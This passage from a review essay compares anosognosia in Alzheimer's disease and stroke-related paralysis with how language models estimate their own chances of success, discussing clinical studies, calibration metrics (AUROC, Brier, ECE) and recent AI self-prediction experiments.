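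Brandt and colleagues gathered 21 studies and conclude that people with Alzheimer's disease judge their memory accurately soon after a test but overestimate it when predicting how they will do. Some of these studies don't fit that conclusion. In one, 20 patients overestimated how many words they had already recalled. Another included 67 people with Alzheimer's disease and 13 with mixed dementia. Between half and two-thirds of the Alzheimer's patients overestimated themselves to a degree extremely rare among healthy people, whether the researchers compared their ratings with a relative's or with the test they had just taken.

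These exceptions could mean that some patients have executive anosognosia, alone or together with the mnemonic type. Or patients with severe memory loss may have forgotten their failures before the test was over, so even asking them straight after it may have been too late. Someone who can't remember the beginning of a list by the end of it will struggle to count how many words he got.

### When totals are right and single answers are not

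Patients' predictions before a test are sometimes accurate. Lenzoni and colleagues describe two studies in which patients with Alzheimer's disease judged their performance on a whole test reasonably well, although they judged individual answers poorly. In the first, by Dodson and colleagues (2011), patients' confidence in each answer was a poor guide to whether it was right, but they predicted their performance on the whole task accurately. In the second, by Rosen and colleagues (2014), patients learned associations between items. They were impaired at predicting which answers they would recognise and at judging afterwards which they had got right. But when asked about their performance in general, they responded appropriately to the features of the task and to feedback.

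A patient can correctly predict how many items she will recall without being able to predict which ones. Suppose she studies ten word pairs, predicts that she will recall three, and does recall three. She also marks the three she expects to recall, but recalls only one of them. She has therefore marked one of her three successes and two of her seven failures. There are 21 ways to match a success with a failure, and she ranks 5 of them correctly, 4 the wrong way round, and 12 as ties. Counting each tie as half, her AUROC is (5 + 6) / 21 ≈ 0.52, barely better than guessing.

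The two judgements also draw on different information. A patient may be able to predict her total score just from knowing that the list is long, the words are unrelated and such tests usually go badly. Judging a single pair requires her to sense how well she has learned it, and Alzheimer's disease damages the memory she would be sensing. She can also lower an overly high estimate of her total during the test without being able to identify particular errors, because she only needs to notice that she keeps failing to recall words.

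Poor memory doesn't fully explain why patients judge their individual answers poorly. Dodson and colleagues gave some patients extra exposure to the material, which brought their memory performance up to the level of the healthy controls. These patients still judged their individual answers less accurately than the controls did.

Other researchers have found better item-by-item judgements. In a study of 16 patients that Brandt and colleagues include, the patients were as accurate as healthy people at assigning confidence to words they had picked out as familiar. In another study, 18 patients' confidence tracked whether they had correctly recollected pictures, although it matched their accuracy less closely than healthy people's confidence did. People with Alzheimer's disease therefore don't always lose the ability to monitor individual items, and the kind of test seems to matter a good deal.

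Andrade and colleagues nevertheless argue that the main fault is in noticing errors. They think anosognosia begins with damage to the system the brain uses to monitor errors in any task. Their evidence comes from 51 people who had memory complaints and deposits of amyloid, a protein linked to Alzheimer's disease, but performed normally on tests when the study began. The researchers recorded participants' electrical brain activity during a word-recognition test. Over five years, 15 participants developed Alzheimer's disease. In these people, a brain signal associated with becoming aware of an error weakened over time, and they showed signs of anosognosia by the time of diagnosis. The signal grew stronger in the other 36.

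This seems to conflict with Stewart and colleagues' finding that patients' estimates improve straight after a test, but both could be right. Failure in a paired-associates test often means that no word comes to mind, which is hard to miss, whereas a wrong answer in a recognition test can feel like a right one. Patients may lose the ability to spot a confident mistake but still notice when they can't think of an answer. Fifteen people are too few to show whether the weakening signal causes the loss of awareness or just accompanies the disease.

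### Trying to put on gloves with one working hand

Forgetting is a less plausible explanation for people who can't move an arm, because the evidence is always present. Kirsch, Mathys and colleagues (2021), in *Updating beliefs beyond the here-and-now*, tested 26 people with left-sided paralysis after a right-hemisphere stroke, 11 with anosognosia for the paralysis and 15 without.

Each patient saw an object that takes two hands to use, such as a pair of gloves or a knife and fork. The examiner asked them to rate from 0 to 10 how well they would be able to use it "in your current state". They then had up to a minute to try, and rated how well they had done. Straight afterwards, they rated again how well they would be able to do it, now that they had tried. The correct rating was always 0. Patients did this twice, once with an object 30 centimetres to the right of their midline and once with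 a different object 30 centimetres to the left. The side matters because people with right-hemisphere damage often have neglect, a tendency to ignore things on their left.

Before trying, the patients with anosognosia rated themselves much higher than the other patients did. After trying, most of them recognised that they had failed, about equally well whether the object had been on the left or the right. Their next predictions, however, depended on which side it had been on. On the right, their new predictions did not differ significantly from their ratings of the attempt, and only three of the ten patients with usable results raised their rating. On the left, most of the eleven raised it again, and only three kept the rating they had just given.

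After failing to put on gloves unaided, one patient still insisted on being able to do it, explaining, "I just could not do it now," and adding that it would be no problem at home. The patient had no time to forget the attempt, and accepted having failed at that moment but did not take this as evidence of a general inability.

Kirsch and colleagues interpret this as a problem with "counterfactual" beliefs, meaning beliefs about what one could do in other times and places. They asked how well patients could do the action in their current state, but never asked separately about tomorrow or about being at home. The patient's remark fits this interpretation but doesn't show how the other ten understood the question.

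They also tried to model how much each failure should count. In a standard Bayesian update, the new estimate is

new = old + w × (observed − old),

where w is the weight given to the new evidence, between 0 and 1. Suppose a patient starts at 8 and rates the attempt 2. With w = 1 the new prediction is 2, with w = 0 it stays at 8, and with w = 1/3 it is 6.

Kirsch and colleagues calculated w in two ways. The confidence version divided patients' confidence in their rating of the attempt by the sum of that confidence and their confidence in the first prediction. The neglect version used w = 1 / (1 + n), where n is a score for how severe the patient's neglect was on standard tests. For objects on the left, patients' actual predictions differed significantly from those of the confidence version (p = 0.04) but not from those of the neglect version (p = 0.67), and the neglect version was significantly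 closer. For objects on the right, patients' predictions did not differ significantly from those of either version.

This is suggestive, but each patient has a single neglect score, so the formula gives a failure the same weight on either side and can't by itself explain why patients learned more from failures on the right. With only ten or eleven patients, a lack of significant error is also weak evidence for any model. Even the main finding, that the side affects how far patients go back on what they have just reported, is fragile because it rests on one attempt per side and a p-value of 0.04.

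Most of these patients noticed that they had failed, but other people with anosognosia do not. *The Phenomenology of Acute Anosognosia for Hemiplegia* (2019) describes patients who, after trying to move a paralysed limb, may claim that it moved. A 2008 experiment by Fotopoulou and colleagues suggests how this could happen. They showed patients a realistic artificial hand. Patients with anosognosia were more likely to report that the motionless hand had moved when they had intended to move it than when they expected someone else to move their arm. When people intend to move, the brain predicts what the movement will be like, and in these patients the prediction seems to have overridden what they saw.

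### Watching the failure on video

If intending to move can keep patients from noticing that they have failed to, they might notice the failure better when they are not trying to move. Besharati, Crucianelli and Fotopoulou (2014), in *Restoring awareness*, review a single case that Fotopoulou, Rudd and colleagues published in 2009. LM, a 76-year-old woman, could not move her left limbs after a stroke. She said she could walk and clap, and reported false memories of walking round the ward and washing and dressing without help.

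The researchers filmed LM answering questions about her paralysis and played her a 90-second clip. She said at once that she had not been very realistic and that the video had changed her mind. She was still aware of her paralysis a month later. Her scores on tests of memory and other abilities had not changed, but her depression rating had risen above average.

Watching the video differed from an ordinary examination in at least three ways. LM saw herself from outside, as she would see another person, and some patients who deny their own paralysis can recognise it in others. She was not trying to move while she watched, so no prediction of movement could interfere. She also heard her own claims. Seeing the arm was not enough on its own, because she had remained unaware when she looked at it in her good field of vision, but the case can't show which of these differences made her aware.

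Many patients recover without treatment. In *The Phenomenology of Acute Anosognosia for Hemiplegia*, a study of 29 patients, the condition had gone within a week in 68%. Natural recovery is unlikely to explain a change of mind during a 90-second clip, but it is much more likely to explain why LM stayed aware for a month, since she might have recovered by then anyway.

Besharati, Kopelman and colleagues (2015), in *Another perspective on anosognosia*, tried video replay with two more patients, one 15 days after a stroke and the other 89 days after. Both immediately became more aware of their paralysis, though not every area of awareness improved. The second patient's improvement is more convincing evidence that the replay helped, because most spontaneous recovery happens before 89 days.

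The effect does not always last. *Knowing and not knowing* (2024), by Allum, Whittaker and Green, describes DT, a man in his fifties with persistent anosognosia after a large brain haemorrhage. Several video sessions had similarly dramatic effects, but his false beliefs came back. All four patients in these reports responded at first, but clinicians are more likely to write up a striking recovery than a case where the video had no effect, so the true success rate is probably lower.

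### Noticing, believing and keeping

The experiments point to different weak links, though none of them tests all three in the same patients.

| Patients | Number | Notice the failure? | Apply it to the next prediction? | Keep it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mild Alzheimer's disease, word pairs | 23 | Largely, straight after the test | Unknown | No, accuracy is back at its old level within an hour |
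| Anosognosia for paralysis, object on the left | 11 | Mostly | Mostly not | Unknown |
| Anosognosia for paralysis, object on the right | 10 of the same 11 | Mostly | Mostly | Unknown |
| Anosognosia for paralysis, video replay | 4, in separate case reports | Yes, after watching | Yes, at first | For at least a month in LM, but not in DT |

Patients with mild Alzheimer's disease most likely have trouble keeping the information that they failed. They may also have trouble noticing the failure, given the brain recordings and the patients who overestimate themselves even after a test. Kirsch and colleagues' patients have trouble believing that they failed, at least for failures on the left. Patients who claim that a motionless arm has moved don't notice the failure. LM seems to have had trouble noticing or believing her failures but not keeping the information, since she held on to the evidence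 once she accepted it.

DT is harder to classify because he may have forgotten what he saw, or remembered it and gone back to explaining it away. The same is true of the patients who learned from their failures on the right, because nobody asked them again an hour later. Stewart and colleagues questioned their patients after a delay, but did not ask them about the next attempt right after the first. Both groups could be asked for a prediction, a rating of the attempt, a new prediction at once and another after an hour. Their answers would show whether believing that an attempt failed and retaining that belief really fail separately.

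## Arguments for and against applying the clinical scheme to AI systems

Researchers can adapt the four clinical measurements to AI systems, and can repeat them thousands of times.

| Clinical measurement | AI measurement | What the system has to go on | What to compare the answer with |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standing self-knowledge | A general statement about its ability at a kind of task | No particular task | Its success rate over many such tasks |
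| Anticipatory awareness | Probability of success before the task | The task description, perhaps the files, but no attempt | The outcome of that task |
| Emergent awareness | Probability of success during the task, asked repeatedly | Its own steps so far and their results | The outcome, and any errors up to that point |
| Post-task judgement | Probability of success after the task | The finished work, but not the grade | The outcome |

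The third row is the weakest match. Clinicians count the errors a patient notices without help, whereas asking an agent for a probability may prompt it to check its work. An agent that breaks something, notices the failure and can repair it may also reasonably keep its estimate of success at 0.8, so an unchanged estimate doesn't show that it missed the error. Researchers therefore also need to count the errors that the agent flags or undoes.

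### What people and language models have in common

*Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on how language models monitor their own performance, uses a similar division from cognitive psychology. It separates knowledge of one's own abilities from judgements about performance made before, during or after a task.

*Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) describes several similarities between people and models. On the same task, both tend to be overconfident, and their confidence can separate right answers from wrong ones about equally well. Training can improve both. Their confidence may also arise in similar ways. One theory holds that people feel sure when the answers that come to mind agree, and researchers can estimate a model's confidence by asking it the same question many times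 and checking how often its answers agree.

People and models differ mostly in the processes that produce their behaviour. Human confidence probably depends on a second-order representation, a separate evaluation of the mental states that produced the answer. Steyvers and Peters think models may not form one unless prompted to. Models are also worse than people at separating their own beliefs from those of a speaker they are interpreting. Liu and colleagues report that models have difficulty adjusting their confidence after seeing how they performed, while people in the same research could do so.

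The choice of rating scale also affects the scores. In one experiment that Liu and colleagues review, models rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and more than 75% of the responses fell on three values. A scale from 0 to 20 gave more informative answers. A researcher who used one scale before the task and another afterwards could produce an apparent dissociation through the change of scale alone.

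These similarities are a reason to try the clinical scheme, but only weak evidence that it fits AI systems. A model's overconfidence may come from its training data or from human raters who preferred answers that expressed no doubt. Neither cause would necessarily split self-assessment into the same parts as brain damage does.

### Separate abilities or one optimistic tendency

The simplest rival explanation is that a system is optimistic in general, which inflates every answer it gives about itself. Suppose it forms a sensible estimate from what it has seen and then multiplies the odds by 4. An estimate of 0.5 (odds of 1 to 1) becomes 0.8, 0.2 becomes 0.5, and 0.8 becomes 0.94. The tasks stay in the same order, so AUROC doesn't change.

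Overconfidence changes even though the optimism is constant. For example, an agent that solves half its tasks might be unable to tell them apart before starting. It reports a 0.8 chance of success on each, so its overconfidence is 0.30. Halfway through, it has enough evidence to divide the tasks into two equal groups, with real chances of 0.2 and 0.8. It now reports 0.5 and 0.94, which average 0.72, so its overconfidence falls to 0.22. On this account, more evidence can never raise average overconfidence, because the inflated estimate is a concave function of the sensible one (its curve flattens as it rises).

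| What researchers look at | If the clinical scheme carries over | If one tendency to optimism explains everything |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which systems are most overconfident | The order can differ between the four measurements | Roughly the same order on all four |
| Overconfidence as the task goes on | Can rise or fall | Falls or stays level |
| AUROC as the task goes on | Can get worse despite the extra evidence | Improves or stays level |
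| A prompt or feedback that lowers one estimate | Can leave the others where they were | Lowers all of them |
| A correction learned from one measurement | May not work for the others | Works for all of them |

As with patients, a difference between two scores could mean only that one question is harder. The best evidence of separate abilities would therefore be a double dissociation, in which one system predicts well but grades its finished work badly and another does the reverse. Extreme optimism can also look like a loss of discrimination. If a system rounds every estimate up to 100%, its AUROC is 0.5, even if it could have distinguished the tasks it would complete from those it would fail.

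Crosson and colleagues' pyramid is stricter, because it allows no accurate predictions without standing self-knowledge. Two studies together provide some evidence against this requirement. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) compared twelve models' descriptions of their own behaviour with what they actually did. On a knowledge test, the models' general statements about how well they would do in each subject had a correlation of only 0.06 with their results, while the average of the other models' results had a correlation of 0.83. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025), most models did better than chance at ranking individual coding tasks by how likely they were to succeed. The two studies used different tasks and mostly different models, so they only hint that prediction can work without standing self-knowledge.

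Blandfort and Pawar also found something that looks like general optimism. Models predicted higher test scores for themselves than for "capable AI agents in general", and put their own rates of harmful behaviour 0.15 lower. Their answers about agents in general predicted their own behaviour at least as well as their answers about themselves did. General optimism can therefore explain how favourable the answers are overall without explaining how well they rank one situation against another.

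### No healthy past

Anosognosia is a failure to recognise a loss. The Sicilian teacher had been able to use her right hand, so what she believed about it had once been true. A model that overrates its programming has usually never been any better at it. (Models that engineers have deliberately run at reduced numerical precision are an exception, because the original model serves as an undamaged baseline.)

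The tests can still be used on subjects that have never lost an ability. The Dublin group's controls had lost no abilities, and the researchers scored their predictions the same way as the patients'.

The objection does rule out borrowing the clinical explanations along with the tests. The "petrified self" explanation requires an earlier self that the patient's beliefs still describe. Blandfort and Pawar report a partial parallel. They trained four models further on records of the models' own behaviour, but this training also changed the behaviour, so the models' new self-descriptions partly fitted the models as they were before it. However, these descriptions were out of date because of the training itself, not because the models failed to update them after later failures. It seems better to keep the word "anosognosia" for patients and to say that an AI system is overconfident or discriminates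 poorly.

### Separate runs

The same patient predicts how a task will go, attempts it and judges the result, but a model may do these in separate runs that share only the underlying network. In their experiment on single-step tasks, Barkan and colleagues use one prompt to get the estimate and another to get the attempt. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), Kaddour, Patel and colleagues use separate agents to estimate success before, during and after a coding task. These agents are all built on the same model as the agent that does the task.

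This matters little for predictions. If a model fixes a certain bug in seven runs out of ten, 0.7 is the right estimate of its chance of success, whichever run produces the estimate. The same is true of general statements about ability.

The reply fails for emergent awareness, which requires noticing one's own errors. An agent that spots a mistake in another agent's steps is more like a patient watching another patient with the same injury. Barkan and colleagues' experiment on longer tasks avoids this problem by asking the working agent itself after each use of a tool. Kaddour and colleagues' design has the separate advantage of keeping the model fixed while changing what the estimating agent can see. But it measures how well a model reviews another agent's work, which may be better or worse than how well it monitors its own.

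### Silent reasoning

Many current models produce hidden reasoning before they answer. When asked for its chance of solving a short problem, such a model can solve the problem, look at the solution and then give a number. That number is a post-task judgement, though it looks like anticipatory awareness.

Barkan and colleagues deal with this by setting the reasoning budget to zero on single-step tasks. But the system without reasoning may not behave like the one people use. Blandfort and Pawar mention that Claude Sonnet 5 answered one question about its own record with reasoning on and refused to answer it with reasoning off.

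The other solution is to choose tasks that are too long to solve by thinking. Kaddour and colleagues' predicting agent can read the code but can't edit or run anything, so it could sketch a repair in its reasoning but couldn't test it. Similarly, a patient asked how many words beginning with F they can produce may quietly try out a few. The researcher only needs to prevent a complete attempt with a visible result.

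### Judging the task instead of oneself

A system could also predict its successes accurately just by recognising which tasks are hard. This is the most serious of the four objections, because it means that even accurate predictions are no reason to credit the system with self-knowledge.

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, trained Llama3-70B to predict whether it would answer exam questions correctly, and its predictions were right 77.6% of the time. Qwen2.5-72B, trained to make the same predictions about Llama, was right 78.2% of the time. These figures alone are weak evidence, because Llama answers about 78.3% of such questions correctly, so always predicting success would have worked about as well as either model. But Xiao and colleagues found no advantage for self-prediction in their other comparisons either.

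Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, explain why a model's advantage in predicting its own success could go unnoticed. Models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions, agreeing about 80% of the time on factual questions and 75% in mathematics, so a prediction based on one model's difficulties will usually suit another. Ashuach and colleagues therefore trained probes (simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations) to predict whether a model would answer correctly, and tested them only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On factual questions, a probe reading the model's own activations beat one reading another model's by roughly 5%. In mathematics it had no advantage. Models do seem to contain information about their own chances on factual questions, perhaps because success depends on whether the model has stored a particular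 fact. But a probe's success doesn't show that the model uses this information when it states a probability.

One further reply is that judging difficulty for others can be a poor guide to one's own results. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025), models rated how hard exam questions would be for students, and for most models these ratings predicted their own mistakes with an AUROC of only about 0.55. Another reply is that difficulty alone doesn't determine how high a system's estimates should be. A system that solves 30% of a set of tasks and one that solves 70% might rank the tasks identically by difficulty, but they should give very different probabilities of success. Ranking tasks can rely on public knowledge about them, but getting the average right, which an overconfident system fails to do, requires knowing something about the system itself, even if only its past record.

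Evidence from tasks other than predicting success is mixed. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), a model's explanation of its own answer was more useful for predicting what that model would do next than explanations from other models that gave the same answer.

### What counts as introspection

Some philosophers would call an accurate estimate introspection regardless of which internal process produced it, and others would deny that current models introspect at all. On the permissive side, Kammerer and Frankish define introspection as a process in which a system represents its current mental states so that it can use the information to guide its behaviour. Comșa and Shanahan (2025) defend a similar "lightweight" account in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, under which a report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state that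 helped to cause it.

They give one example that doesn't count and one that does. In the first, Google's Gemini wrote a poem about elephants and then described reading it aloud several times, which it couldn't do. The model was most likely imitating how people describe writing. In the second, Gemini used the style of its text to infer its own "temperature", a setting that controls how random its word choice is. This counts because the temperature shaped the text, which led to the report.

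Zakharova, in *Missing the Subject*, rejects the lightweight account for three reasons. Introspection takes time, so it needs a subject that lasts, and in her view a model has only a transcript that it rereads at every turn. Introspection also leaves no doubt about whose state it is. Someone who feels hungry can't sensibly wonder who is hungry, but a model that judges sampling temperature from a paragraph could be judging another model's paragraph. Finally, a heating system monitors itself to guide its behaviour when its thermostats track each room, adjust the radiators and send readings to a phone, but nobody thinks it introspects.

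The heating system is the hardest case for the lightweight account. Kammerer and Frankish can answer that a thermostat's states aren't mental. Zakharova replies that their account doesn't require a system to represent its states *as* mental, so the monitoring could work the same way in a thermostat as in a system with mental states. Her argument about a lasting subject is less decisive, and she acknowledges that some would accept a subject that exists for a single pass through the network.

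Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, suggest a testable requirement for introspection. A system's way of learning about its internal states must be more reliable than any method that would take an outsider the same effort. A person who learns she has a fever by reading a thermometer does not meet this requirement, since anyone could read it. The four models they tested did not meet it either. When asked for a "crazy" sentence, the models nearly always reported a high sampling temperature, whatever the real setting. They were also no more accurate about their own temperature than about other models'.

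Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that introspection requires both privileged access and evidence that the system represents its own states as states. In earlier experiments, models sometimes detected that researchers had inserted a concept directly into their activations. Singh and colleagues added trials in which only the wording of the prompt pushed the model toward the concept. Four models often mistook these trials for insertions, which suggests that they detect something unusual without identifying its source.

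### Measuring calibration anyway

Measuring calibration requires only a system's stated probabilities and the outcomes. The Brier score and AUROC are the same whether the system produced those probabilities by inspecting its activations, recognising hard tasks or looking up its past results. Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *AI Awareness*, argue on similar grounds for studying awareness in AI as a measurable function, separately from consciousness.

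Clinicians already count patients as more aware even when that awareness does not come from introspection. LM, the woman who recognised her paralysis on video, learned about it from evidence that her doctor could have used equally well. Watching the clip was therefore not introspection by Zakharova's standard or Song and colleagues', but her doctors still had good reason to count her as more aware.

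The dispute matters more for predicting when accurate estimates will become inaccurate. If an agent estimates its chances only from how hard tasks usually are for AI systems, and someone removes the tool it uses to run tests, its estimates will stay the same because the tasks look the same, but its success rate will fall. An agent that also used information about its own condition could lower its estimates.

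## Experiments that ask AI systems to predict success before a task

Most research on self-assessment in language models has examined how they rate answers they have already given. Barkan and colleagues point out that estimates made before an attempt have been studied much less, and that earlier work on them covered only single-step tasks.

### A trained estimate of "I know"

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters to estimate whether they could answer a question, without first proposing an answer. They called the estimate P(IK), for "I know". The model gave this estimate through an extra output added to the network, not in words, and the researchers trained the whole model so that the output matched how often it answered correctly. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question.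 If 20 were right, the training data contained that question 20 times labelled "I know" and 10 times labelled "I don't know", which pushes the estimate towards two-thirds.

The researchers trained one version on trivia alone and another on trivia, arithmetic, story completion and Python functions. They did not train either version on the school maths problems.

| Test tasks | Trivia only: AUROC | Trivia only: Brier | Four kinds of task: AUROC | Four kinds of task: Brier |
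| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| Story completion | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| School maths problems | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |

The arithmetic row shows that discrimination carried over to a new kind of task much better than calibration. The model trained only on trivia was very good at ranking arithmetic problems by how likely it was to solve them, but its probabilities didn't match how often it succeeded, so its Brier score was worse than on trivia. These models were mostly underconfident on new kinds of task. For example, the trivia-trained model gave low estimates for nearly everything in story completion.

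Kadavath and colleagues also worried that the model might be learning how hard questions are in general. To check, they compared two models of equal size but different training data on trivia questions that only one of them got right. Model A's average estimate was 0.463 on the questions only A could answer and 0.408 on those only B could answer. Model B's averages were 0.477 on its own questions and 0.409 on A's. Each model's estimates were therefore higher on the questions it could answer, but only by about six percentage points.

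They did respond to what the model had in front of it. Asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, the largest model gave itself an 18% chance. With a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame added to the prompt, it gave 78%. (An article makes the question easier for anyone, so this is not evidence of self-knowledge in particular.)

In *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten models to predict their accuracy before answering. On unfamiliar subjects, the predictions tracked how consistent a model's answers were rather than whether they were right, which helps explain why such training carries over only in part.

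Training a model to predict its own success shows what information it can learn to use, but an evaluator can't infer from this how a finished system will answer when simply asked for its chances of success.

### Python tasks with silent reasoning switched off

In their first experiment, Barkan and colleagues showed models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families 1,140 Python tasks from the BigCodeBench benchmark. They told each model not to solve the problem, warned that failing it later would be a very costly mistake, and asked only for its percentage chance of success. They also set the reasoning budget to zero to prevent silent attempts. They then used a separate prompt to have the model write the code, and ran automatic tests to check whether it worked.

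Every model was overconfident, despite the warning, but most ranked the tasks by likelihood of success better than chance. Barkan and colleagues ordered the models in each family by general capability. Only the Claude models improved with capability: their overconfidence fell at every step, and their ranking, measured by AUROC, tended to get better. The GPT and Llama models showed no trend. The Claude models started from a low level, though, and most still ranked tasks less well than several GPT and Llama models did. The newest models tested were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, so the results only cover models up to late 2025.

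Falling overconfidence does not by itself show better self-knowledge, because a model whose estimates never change becomes less overconfident whenever it gets better at programming. The rise in AUROC is harder to explain this way, so it is better evidence that the Claude models' estimates improved in some way.

A model could achieve a good AUROC by judging how hard tasks are for language models in general, without judging its own ability. When Barkan and colleagues selected tasks for a later experiment, they found 271 that all the models they had tested until then could solve and 193 that none could. A model could predict its results on those 464 tasks, about 41% of the benchmark, from their general difficulty alone. A stricter test would calculate AUROC only on the tasks where the models' results differ.

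### Command-line tasks

*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) used two sets of longer tasks that an agent completes by typing commands into a computer terminal, such as configuring a server or repairing a code repository. It tested GLM-5.2, one of the strongest open-weight models of 2026, and two models small enough to run on a consumer device: Qwen3.5-9B and Tmax-9B, a version of Qwen3.5-9B trained further on terminal tasks.

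Before each task, the model saw only the instructions and gave a probability of success. The researchers asked five times and averaged the answers. They estimated the actual success rate from up to 32 attempts per task, which is much more reliable than using a single attempt. The results below are for the easier benchmark, which has 100 tasks. Each mean prediction is the success rate plus the reported overconfidence. The last column is the Brier score a model would get by always predicting its own success rate.

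| Model | Success rate | Mean prediction | Overconfidence | Brier score | Brier score of a constant prediction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-5.2 | 73% | 86% | 13 points | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Tmax-9B | 55% | 77% | 22 points | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 80% | 38 points | 0.40 | 0.24 |

None of the models did better than the constant prediction. Subtracting each model's average overconfidence from all its estimates would lower the Brier scores to about 0.19, 0.25 and 0.26, roughly level with the constant predictions, so the estimates for individual tasks would still add little to knowing the model's average success rate. They might rank the tasks usefully if their only remaining flaw were being too spread out, but Suvarna and colleagues do not report AUROC.

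Tmax-9B's extra training raised its success rate by 13 points over Qwen3.5-9B's and lowered its mean prediction by only about 3, so most of the fall in overconfidence came from better performance. On the harder benchmark, Tmax-9B was overconfident by 24 points and Qwen3.5-9B by 41. Lower predictions explain a larger share of the difference there, but still less than half.

Suvarna and colleagues describe two example tasks. On one involving login tokens and a web connection, Qwen3.5-9B predicted an 88% chance of success and failed all 32 attempts, while GLM-5.2 also predicted 88% and solved 26 of 32. One would expect models with such different abilities to give identical estimates if they were judging the task rather than themselves. The other task, which involved a machine-learning tool, suggests the opposite, because the estimates differed in the same direction as the results. Qwen3.5-9B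 predicted 18% and solved 1 of 32, while GLM-5.2 predicted 96% and solved 29.

### Recognising a success

Suvarna and colleagues also tested whether the models could recognise a successful attempt once it was finished. For each task, they had every model read the logs of 32 attempts by Qwen3.5-9B and score each attempt from 0 to 1. They then checked whether the attempt with the highest score had passed.

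On the easier benchmark, picking an attempt at random would succeed 42% of the time, and perfect judgement would succeed 85% of the time, because some tasks had no successful attempt to choose. Qwen3.5-9B's choices passed 54% of the time, Tmax-9B's 55% and GLM-5.2's 65%, so GLM-5.2 closed about half the gap between random and perfect choice, and the small models less than a third. On the harder benchmark, GLM-5.2 closed 65% of the gap and the small models 41–45%, with the three models in the same order.

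Qwen3.5-9B sensibly predicted an 18% chance of success on the machine-learning task, but then judged 31 of its 32 finished attempts successful, although only one was. This would be a clear dissociation between predicting failure and recognising it if it held across many tasks, but the researchers chose this task as an illustration. Over the whole benchmark, GLM-5.2 was best at both prediction and recognition, and Qwen3.5-9B was worst at both. Differences in either general ability or a single tendency to optimism would produce that order.

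The models showed little sign of judging their own work better than other models' work. On the easier benchmark, GLM-5.2 recovered 74% of the distance when it judged its own attempts and 72% when it judged Tmax-9B's.

### How far estimates follow difficulty

In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) studied how predictions change as questions get harder. They tested three 2024 models, Llama-3-70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o, on multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology at high-school, college and expert level. Each model saw ten questions at once and estimated how many it could answer correctly, without answering any. It answered the questions in response to a separate prompt.

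The models underestimated their performance on easy questions and overestimated it on hard ones. People do the same, but their estimates change more with difficulty. Xu and colleagues describe the estimates of Llama-3-70B and Claude 3 Sonnet as relatively flat, as if each model had a standard level of confidence. They found that GPT-4o's estimates varied more with difficulty.

"Flat" is only an approximate description of the estimates. ECE is always at least as large as the gap between the average estimate and accuracy, so the published scores limit what the average estimates could have been. Llama-3-70B got 34% of the expert physics questions right with an ECE of 17 points, so its average estimate was at most 51%. In college biology, it got 90% right with the same ECE, so its average estimate was at least 73%. Its average estimate was therefore at least 22 points higher in biology than in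 physics, while its accuracy was 56 points higher.

Some flattening is also reasonable. If a model can only partly tell easy questions from hard ones, its best estimate for each question will be closer to its average success rate than the true probability is. The model will look overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, even if its probabilities are well calibrated.

GPT-4o predicted its score much more accurately on questions without answer options. On 100 fairly easy factual questions, it predicted 75% and got 74% right. On 100 obscure ones, it predicted 25% and got 36% right. When it answered the questions first and then estimated its score, it estimated 78% on both sets. Answering first therefore made its estimate for the obscure questions far worse. The effect was smaller on expert physics questions, where its expected calibration error was 21 points when it estimated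 beforehand and 32 points when it answered first.

Xu and colleagues also found that models gave higher estimates when told to answer as an expert and lower ones when told to answer as a layperson, although their accuracy hardly changed. A stated probability can therefore depend on the role in the prompt as well as on any information the model has about its chances of success.

The agents' predictions in *Blind Spots* tracked difficulty more closely. From the easier benchmark to the harder one, success rates fell by about 11 points for GLM-5.2, 24 for Tmax-9B and 20 for Qwen3.5-9B. Their mean predictions, which were already too high on the easier benchmark, fell by about 9, 22 and 17. But these are averages, and a model could lower its average prediction correctly by noticing that one benchmark's instructions look more demanding, while still misjudging most individual tasks.

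Small changes to a task can also alter a model's estimate of success. In *Mirage of Mastery* (2025), models judged whether tasks were feasible for them, and the researchers then altered the tasks slightly. Every model changed its judgement in more than 45% of cases. The researchers think that models are confident about a task because they have memorised its solution, and lose that confidence when the wording no longer matches. Some of the changed judgements may have been correct, since a small alteration can make a problem much harder.

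### What models claim about themselves in general

All of these predictions concern particular tasks. Standing self-knowledge is a separate measurement, and here many recent models err in the opposite direction.

In *LADDER*, Yin, Liang and colleagues (2026) asked 18 models to estimate their own accuracy in each of 20 exam subjects, with no record of past answers. They compared these estimates with the models' results on four-option questions. The models also gave their confidence with each answer, which is closer to a post-task judgement. Here are five of the 18 models.

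| Model | Accuracy | Average error of its general claims | ECE of its confidence in single answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 61% | +0.25 | 0.26 |
| Llama-3-8B | 58% | −0.03 | 0.36 |
| GPT-5.5 | 93% | −0.06 | 0.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90% | −0.23 | 0.02 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 93% | −0.68 | 0.05 |

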